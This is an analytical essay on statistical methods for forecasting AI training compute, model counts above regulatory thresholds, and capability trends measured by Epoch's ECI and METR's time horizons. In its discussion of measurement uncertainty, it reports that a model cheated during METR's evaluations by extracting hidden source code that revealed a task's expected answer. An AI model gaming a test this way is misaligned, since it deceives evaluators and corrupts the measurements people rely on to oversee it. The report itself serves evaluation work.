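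If one trend line fits all eras but the scatter around it differs between them, the usual correction is weighted least squares. It divides each squared residual by the variance of that model's era, so models from noisier eras have less influence on the line. The analyst first fits an unweighted line, estimates each era's variance from its residuals, and then refits the line with the weights they give. The prediction interval has to use the σ of the era being forecast.

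Suppose 20 models with a σ of 1.5 OOM appear over ten years, followed by 20 models with a σ of 0.75 OOM over the next ten, all on the same trend. For a forecast two years ahead, an ordinary fit with a pooled σ gives a 90% interval of a factor of about 120 either way. Using a weighted fit and the later σ narrows that to a factor of 22. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from the later σ, since weighting lowers the error in the line only from 0.33 to 0.31 OOM. Fitting only the later 20 models gives a factor of 27, so an analyst who isn't sure that the slope stayed the same can drop the early era with only a slightly wider interval.

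### Breaks that no fixed line includes

The prediction interval applies only if the same line continues. It is computed from past dates and residuals, which contain no information about the chance that the slope will change.

A 90% interval from the 1952–2009 compute fit would have reached about 3 OOM (a factor of 1,000) above the trend line in the 2010s. But compute then grew by 0.48 OOM a year more than the line implied, so even without a jump in level, the average new model would have been above the interval's upper limit by about 2016.

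A forecaster can add a term for breaks in the trend, but has to choose its size by judgement. If the slope changes once a decade on average, by a typical 0.3 OOM a year in either direction, the extra variance after h years is 0.1 × 0.3² × h³ / 3. This gives a typical extra error of 0.15 OOM after two years, 0.6 after five and 1.7 after ten. The 0.3 is a guess between the slope changes of about 0.5 around 2010 and 0.2 around 2018. With these inputs, breaks add little to the error of a two-year forecast for a single model, but account for most of the error in a ten-year forecast of the frontier.

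### A random walk with drift

Another approach drops the assumption that the series returns to a fixed line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the logged cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + noise

Here μ is the average yearly change, and the noise consists of permanent shocks with standard deviation K. A forecast therefore starts from the latest value and adds μ for each year ahead, wherever a fitted line would have been. If the analyst estimates μ and K from the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead, in units of the estimated K², is

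(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the brackets comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and it would remain even if μ were known exactly. The τ²/m comes from the error in μ. The fraction in front allows for K also being an estimate. The table compares this with a fixed line through ten yearly points, with the corresponding allowance for an estimated σ.

| Years ahead | Typical error, fixed line | Typical error, random walk (m = 10) |
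|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 σ | 1.2 K |
| 5 | 1.7 σ | 3.1 K |
| 10 | 2.2 σ | 5.1 K |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each based on the five preceding yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. The formula worked well, but a version in which neighbouring shocks are positively correlated matched the growth in errors more closely. This correlation makes the errors larger. A correlation parameter of 0.5, for example, would raise the ten-year error in the table by about 30%.

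Several of the technologies had breaks in their trends. The model doesn't represent these breaks, but the hindcast errors include their effects, which is an advantage over an interval calculated from residuals. Farmer and Lafond cite earlier studies in which residual-based intervals were too narrow. They also conclude that breaks were neither large nor common enough to make forecasting hopeless, at least for technology costs.

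Adding an explanatory variable to such forecasts may not narrow them much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) uses the same error formula as a benchmark and compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. The production-based forecasts were only slightly better, and both methods mostly missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

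To apply the formula to compute, a forecaster needs a value for K. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster were also noisier: K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both in natural logarithms. If this held for training compute, growth of 5 times a year would imply a K of 0.54 OOM. That is a long extrapolation, because compute has grown at about twice the rate of improvement in DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the data. But the value is plausible given how much the yearly change has varied. The largest models of 2023, 2024 and 2025 used about 5 × 10^25, 4 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the change went from slightly negative to more than 1 OOM. With a K of 0.5 and ten past changes, the typical error five years ahead is 1.6 OOM, or a factor of 36.

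Compute probably has both temporary and lasting shocks. The AlphaGo Zero shock was temporary, according to the estimates available at the time. A new data centre or a larger budget has a lasting effect and raises the starting point for the next model. A reasonable compromise is to start the forecast from the average of several recent frontier models and let the interval widen with the horizon, as it does in a random walk.

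### The typical model and the largest one

A trend line fitted to notable models forecasts the typical model. The largest model lies well above that line, and the gap grows with the number of models. If residuals are normal and independent, the expected maximum is 1.54σ above the mean among 10 models and 2.51σ among 100. With a σ of 1.35 OOM, these gaps are 2.1 and 3.4 OOM. Releasing 100 models instead of 10 would therefore raise the frontier by 1.3 OOM, a factor of 20, without any growth in the typical model. This equals almost two years of frontier growth at 0.7 OOM a year.

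The number of releases doesn't rise that quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 61 notable models with compute estimates in 2025 and 140 in 2030. Under the same assumptions, this increase would add about 0.4 OOM to the maximum over five years, about a ninth of the frontier's gain at its current rate.

The maximum is also easier to forecast than a single model, because an unusually low model has no effect on it. With the same σ of 1.35, the maximum has a standard deviation of 0.8 OOM among 10 models and 0.6 OOM among 100.

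These figures overstate the effect of extra releases if the models aren't independent. Companies react to each other's releases, several models can come from one company with one budget, and all developers depend on the same supply of chips. If half the variance came from influences common to all models, going from 10 releases to 100 would raise the maximum by 0.9 OOM instead of 1.3. A very large run can also displace others by using chips they need.

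The shape of the distribution matters even more. A normal distribution has no upper limit, but budgets and data centres limit how large a run can be. If residuals were spread evenly over a fixed range with the same σ of 1.35, the range would be 4.7 OOM wide. The largest of ten models would on average fall 0.43 OOM below the top of that range, and the largest of 100 would fall 0.05 below it, so ten times as many releases would raise the expected maximum by less than 0.4 OOM. Fitting the frontier directly is therefore a better way to forecast the largest run than adding a multiple of σ to the trend line for notable models.

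### Counting models above a threshold

Some laws apply above a fixed amount of compute, so the number of models that exceed it is a third important quantity. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and places extra obligations on its provider. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

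Scatter affects the count directly, whereas it affects a slope only through the slope's precision. With normal residuals, the expected number above a threshold c is

N × [1 − Φ((c − ŷ)/σ)]

where N is the number of models released and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The next table gives the result for 100 models at both ends of the estimated range of σ for notable models.

| Threshold | Models above it, σ = 1.0 | Models above it, σ = 1.5 |
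|---|---|---|
| 2 OOM above the line | 2 | 9 |
| 1 OOM above the line | 16 | 25 |
| On the line | 50 | 50 |
| 1 OOM below the line | 84 | 75 |

Wider scatter can quadruple the number of models forecast to exceed a threshold that is still far above the typical model, but it lowers that number once the trend line has passed the threshold.

#### Two forecasts from 2025

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. They work down from the largest training run instead of using residuals around a trend line. They project total training compute, assign a share s of it to the largest model, and divide the compute among model sizes using the exponent k from their historical data, where it was between about 0.9 and 1.1.

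The effect of each input is easiest to see for k = 1, where the number of models within D orders of magnitude (OOM) of the largest is 2.3 × D/s. A share s of 46%, as in 2020, gives 5 models within one OOM, and a share of 15%, as in 2022, gives 15. The exponent k hardly matters that close to the frontier, but within three OOM, a share of 15% gives 60 models if k is 0.9 and 37 if it is 1.1. The assumed spread therefore matters more as the frontier moves away from a fixed threshold.

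Kumar and Manning estimate that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (both 90% intervals). They expect each year to add more models than the year before. By contrast, their median forecast for models within one order of magnitude of the largest training run at the time is 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028.

A rough calculation reproduces these results. It uses 15 models per OOM a year and starts from Grok 4, which was 1.7 OOM above 10^25 in 2025. If the frontier rises by 0.7 OOM a year, about 165 models pass 10^25 in 2025–2028, plus some 20 from earlier years, and about 105 pass 10^26. Both totals are near the middle of the published intervals. The annual count rises by about ten models each year because the frontier moves another 0.7 OOM above the threshold.

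For its own forecast, Epoch AI fits one log-linear trend to notable models from 2010 to 2024. It shifts the distribution of the residuals so that the largest training run is at the top, then reshapes the upper end to match a projected number of models within one order of magnitude of the largest. It samples each year's models from the resulting distribution.

| Notable models above 10^26 FLOP | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
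|---|---|---|---|
| By 2026 | – | 10 | – |
| By 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| By 2028 | – | 80 | – |
| By 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median path would reach roughly 140 by the start of 2029, near the top of the interval from Kumar and Manning. The conservative and aggressive cases differ in investment, the number of releases and how many models come close to the largest.

Epoch AI found no clear trend in the shape of the residuals over the years, so it pooled them. But the shape varied a lot from year to year, and switching between 2010's and 2017's residuals can change the counts by up to a factor of two. The spread of compute and the total number of models affected the results more consistently than investment did. When Epoch AI tested the method on past data, its forecasts for 2024 missed by an average of 5 models across four thresholds with a 2022 cutoff, and by 8.5 with a 2019 cutoff.

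#### The count so far

Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the newest of them from mid-2025, and another 22 that it can't rule out. About 12 of the 33 came out in the first half of 2025. Reaching the bottom of the interval for 2028 would take another 70 in three and a half years, or 20 a year. That is slower than the pace of early 2025, so the low end looks cautious. The list is little help in judging the upper end, because it stops before most of the predicted growth. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the coming months, which would fit either forecast.

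Estimation errors matter more for a count of models above 10^25 FLOP than for a trend. When Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, its estimates miss by a factor of 2.2 on average. Twelve of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so an error of that size could put any of them below the threshold. Eight others have no numerical estimate and are on the list because of their performance and their developers' resources.

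The legal count may also differ from both forecasts. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model built from it, as one model, but notes that guidelines for the AI Act treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The notable-model dataset also misses many smaller models. At least 324 models probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, and only 156 of those counted as notable. As frontier models move further above 10^25 FLOP, more of the models that the law covers will be the smaller kind that the dataset often misses.

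Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the threshold, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi. Raising it to 10^26, an increase of 1 OOM, would offset about 1.4 years of growth at the frontier's current rate of 0.7 OOM a year.

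## Trends in model performance

Unlike training compute and parameter counts, test scores have an upper limit. Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model gets right, so scores bunch together near 0 and 100, and a rising straight-line trend eventually passes 100. Forecasters therefore convert scores to an unbounded scale before fitting a trend. The two series they use most are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and the time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete and comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

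### Percentage scores and the logit

The usual conversion for a score p, written as a fraction, is the logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

It is zero at 50% and has no limit in either direction. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 5% to 95% in four years, at a constant rate on this scale:

| Year | Logit | Score | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.94 | 5% | – |
| 1 | −1.47 | 19% | 14 points |
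| 2 | 0 | 50% | 31 points |
| 3 | 1.47 | 81% | 31 points |
| 4 | 2.94 | 95% | 14 points |

Progress appears to speed up after year 1 and slow down after year 3 when measured only in percentages, although the logit rose steadily throughout. Extending a straight line through the scores for years 1 to 3 gives a forecast of 113% for year 4.

The percentage scale also distorts the scatter. If models typically lie 0.5 logits from the trend, their scores differ from it by about 12 percentage points when the trend is at 50%, but by only 2 or 3 when it is at 95%. Residuals measured in percentage points would therefore shrink as scores approach 100%.

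The logit also has problems near 0 and 100%. Scores of exactly 0 or 100% become infinite, and on a test of 100 questions, going from 98 to 99 right answers counts as much as going from 50 to 67. Because of lucky guesses and faulty questions, the real limits are rarely 0 and 100%. Converting the scores also doesn't make a benchmark last longer. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is very little time for estimating a slope, let alone a change of slope.

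### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI gets around this by joining benchmarks end to end. Epoch AI launched it with nearly 40 of them. The method comes from educational testing: each model gets an ability θ, and each benchmark gets a difficulty b and a steepness a, chosen so that the predicted scores come close to the real ones:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The logit of this expected score is a(θ − b), so ability θ is in effect a logit corrected for the test's difficulty b. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests.

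The index's scale has no ceiling and no natural unit. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so growth between those two models is 17.7 points a year by definition. Only a comparison between periods can show that progress sped up, and it assumes that ten points mean as much at the bottom of the scale as at the top. The essay *General capability* disputes that assumption, comparing the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals. It adds that the choice of benchmarks depends on the models available at the time.

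#### One line or two

Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in the performance of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept the 17 that set a record on release and fitted a line whose slope changes once, trying 5,000 possible dates for the change. The date that fitted best was 8 April 2024. Performance grew by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which Epoch AI summarises as a 90% acceleration.

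| | Parameters counted | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Kinked line | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The kinked line's 3.4-point lead on BIC is weak evidence for a kink on the scale Lohn uses. Epoch AI counted the kink as two extra parameters here, but its 2024 figures for training compute imply a count of three. With three, the lead would shrink to about 0.6 points. The kinked line had the lower BIC in about 80% of bootstrap resamples, but resampling tends to favour the more flexible model.

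The early records among the 17 are also much noisier. Refitting the kinked line to the published scores gives a typical residual of 4.6 points for the five records up to GPT-4 and 1.6 points for the twelve after it. Those five account for more than three-quarters of the squared error. The early scores are based on few benchmarks, sometimes only three or four. PaLM, a 2022 Google model, has an interval from 99 to 119.

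One record may also have the wrong date. The dataset dates Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 132.3 to May 2024, but Epoch AI's later data give the May version 127.2 and the September version 132.7. Replacing that point with the next record, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moves the best break only to about the start of May and raises the speed-up from 1.85 to about 2, so the result doesn't depend on that date.

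#### April or September 2024

A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data to 1 September 2026, separates reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, from other models instead of searching for a date to split the trend. The reasoning frontier starts with OpenAI's o1-mini on 12 September 2024 and rises by 14 points a year. The non-reasoning frontier, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's dashboard still gave 14 points a year on 5 November 2026.

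The earlier analysis placed the kink in April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. September 2024 is just outside that interval, but the two dates can still describe the same event. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line is at 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points. If the reasoning line is extended backwards, it meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024. A kinked line can't jump, so it has to start bending months early to reach the higher level in time. The best-fitting date therefore depends on whether the model allows a jump, and April 2024 is weak evidence about the cause, since no reasoning model was on the market then.

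The growth rate after the break is much better known than the date of the break. In the earlier analysis, the 90% interval for the rate is 13 to 18 points a year, which includes the later estimate of 14.

#### Forecasts from the two lines

The earlier fit ended in December 2025, so the records of 2026 can test it. The next table extends both lines, refitted to the 17 published scores:

| Model | Release | One line | Kinked line | Score |
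|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 153.2 | 157.7 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 154.0 | 158.8 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 155.5 | 160.9 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 156.9 | 162.9 | 162.5 |

The kinked line is within 1.5 points of all four records, and the single line is 3 to 6 points too low. This supports separate lines more clearly than anything in the compute data, but the records cover only half a year and come from two companies. The scores also come from a newer edition of the index, which changed some older models' scores by more than a point. OpenAI's o3-pro, one of the 17 records, fell from 148.8 to 147.5.

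Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) runs a broader test of this kind. It fits eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the data up to a cutoff date, measures their errors over the next six months, then moves the cutoff forward and repeats. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the most accurate forecasts of the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The line for reasoning models starts with a one-off jump and then rises two to three times as fast as the line for non-reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves were almost as accurate, which is consistent with Epoch AI's caution that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single breakpoint suggests.

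The winning model benefits from some hindsight, because a forecaster in September 2024 would have had to put o1-mini and o1-preview on a new line when they were the only models on it. The result may also hold only for certain skills. On WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a single line fitted best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained for such conditions, but notes that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect most breaks. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and training by trial and error works well.

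### METR's time horizon

METR avoids the percentage scale by asking how long a task has to be before a model fails half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines length as the time the task takes a human expert, not the time the model spends on it. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR models the chance of success as

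p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β separately for each model. This is again a logistic curve, with the logarithm of human time in place of a benchmark's difficulty.

Horizons are measured in hours, so a doubling has a concrete meaning that a ten-point rise in ECI lacks. But the choice of tasks still limits how long a horizon can be measured. No task in the suite METR used until late 2026 takes more than 30 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

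#### Doubling times from 89 to 196 days

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster in 2024. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January and published these doubling times, with intervals for three of them:

| Models released | Old suite | New suite |
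|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 89 days multiplies the horizon by about 17 a year, and one of 196 days multiplies it by 3.6. Each later starting date gives a faster trend, which is consistent with acceleration, but on the old suite the intervals for the trends from 2019 and 2023 overlap almost completely. They separate on the new suite mainly because the same models were re-scored. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulty. The figure for 2019 also combines old-suite values for the earliest models with new-suite values for the rest.

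METR has compared an exponential curve only with linear and hyperbolic ones, using data to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than both. It hasn't published a test of one exponential against two. Epoch AI fitted a change in growth rate to METR's data and dated it to October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards.

How large the acceleration looks depends on what it is compared with. On the old suite's estimates, the record passed through a slow stretch before it sped up:

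| From | To | Horizon (minutes) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, November 2019 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 0.04 to 5.4 | about 170 days |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 5.4 to 19 | 258 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 19 to 289 | 132 days |

Growth in the latest stretch was almost twice as fast as in the stretch just before it and about a third faster than in 2019–2023. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's horizon were 34 minutes, the top of its confidence interval, both differences would disappear, and all three stretches would have a doubling time of about 170 days. The next three records measured 22, 30 and 39 minutes, so they would have to be underestimates too. That is possible because METR scores every model on the same tasks, and a fault in those tasks could affect them all.

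In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He finds that difficulty for the models is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

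Frontier models crossed that flat region in 2024, when the fastest published trend also begins. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from how performance is measured. Measurement can't explain all of it, because growth didn't slow once models were past the region. On the new suite, the doubling time is 117 days from the GPT-4 version of November 2023 (3.6 minutes) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes), and 113 days from there to Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes).

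Later data have favoured the middle window, which starts in 2023. Poleg's *Old/New* reports that METR's fits to 26 models up to April 2026 give doubling times of about 188 days over the whole record and about 129 days since 2023, almost unchanged from January.

#### A 73-day hindcast

Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The table extends the January trends across those 73 days, from the central estimate for Opus 4.5 and from the two ends of its interval:

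| Doubling time | From 320 minutes | From 170 minutes | From 729 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 9.4 hours | 5.0 hours | 21.5 hours |
| 131 days | 7.9 hours | 4.2 hours | 17.9 hours |
| 196 days | 6.9 hours | 3.7 hours | 15.7 hours |

METR measured a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The fastest trend came closest, but its forecast was still too low. This is weak evidence for that trend, because the forecasts with doubling times of 89 and 196 days differ by a factor of only 1.4 after 73 days, while the starting point is uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction. The two forecasts differ by a factor of two only after 161 days.

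The method also changed between the two measurements. Until March 2026, METR's software included a penalty that made the fitted success curves too shallow. Removing it lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and early ones by less (METR, 2026). The January figure for Opus 4.5 includes the error, but the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 doesn't. Correcting the Opus 4.5 figure, where the forecasts start, would put them all further below 12 hours. The error has little effect on the long-run trend, since taking 20% off the Opus 4.5 figure lengthens the average doubling time since GPT-4 only from 151 to 159 days.

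Counting only METR's private tasks reverses the result. The horizon of Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, and the slowest trend comes closest to it. Almost all of the drop comes from excluding RE-Bench, a public set of five machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks.

### When measurement becomes the scatter

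For compute, the residuals mostly reflect real differences between models. Near the top of METR's suite, they increasingly reflect how METR measures. Its March analysis gives these horizons for Opus 4.6, all from essentially the same runs:

| Treatment of the data | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
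| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is the strangest, because better results shorten a model's horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks make the logistic curve shallow, and a shallow curve crosses 50% later. The curve for Opus 4.6 is so shallow that its 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes. With a curve that shallow, raising the success rate on long tasks by 5 percentage points would lengthen the 50% horizon by about 40%.

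The task lengths are uncertain too. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Its analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are probably too high on average, since estimates that err upward are more likely to be among the longest.

The largest uncertainty with GPT-5.6 Sol was what to count as success. METR (2026) evaluated this OpenAI model in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

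| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement. The range from 11.3 to 270 hours spans 1.4 orders of magnitude, or more than a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of 129 days. Over that period, the choice of trend line makes less difference than this spread. Adding GPT-5.6 Sol to the fit could support either a slowdown or an explosion, depending on the scoring rule.

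One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), says that many people overstate the precision of time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* goes further and objects to contrived tasks and a small, biased sample of human testers. If the gap between unrealistic tasks and real work stayed constant, it would shift the whole line without changing its slope, but a growing gap would make the slope misleading.

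In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap is growing. He compares forecasts with OpenAI's data on its internal research tasks, where the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. The data cover only four months and one company, but they measure what many users of the chart want to forecast.

### The readings of November 2026

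METR published a new suite on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add in their title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success takes judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend for checkable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

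Two weeks earlier, after studying internal data at Anthropic, METR had reported that a further break may have occurred in October 2025. Its main result, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that Anthropic's models have since improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a benchmark index the company uses, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

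Public models alone don't establish this break. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the commentator Zvi accepts that their results also fit a one-time step at Anthropic's Claude Mythos with no change in the rate of improvement. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule out that explanation.

The public ECI scores are consistent with either view. From GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record score rose at 18 points a year, well above the trend of 14. But no model in Epoch AI's data beat Fable 5 over the next two months, so the rate from October to mid-August is 14.4 points a year.
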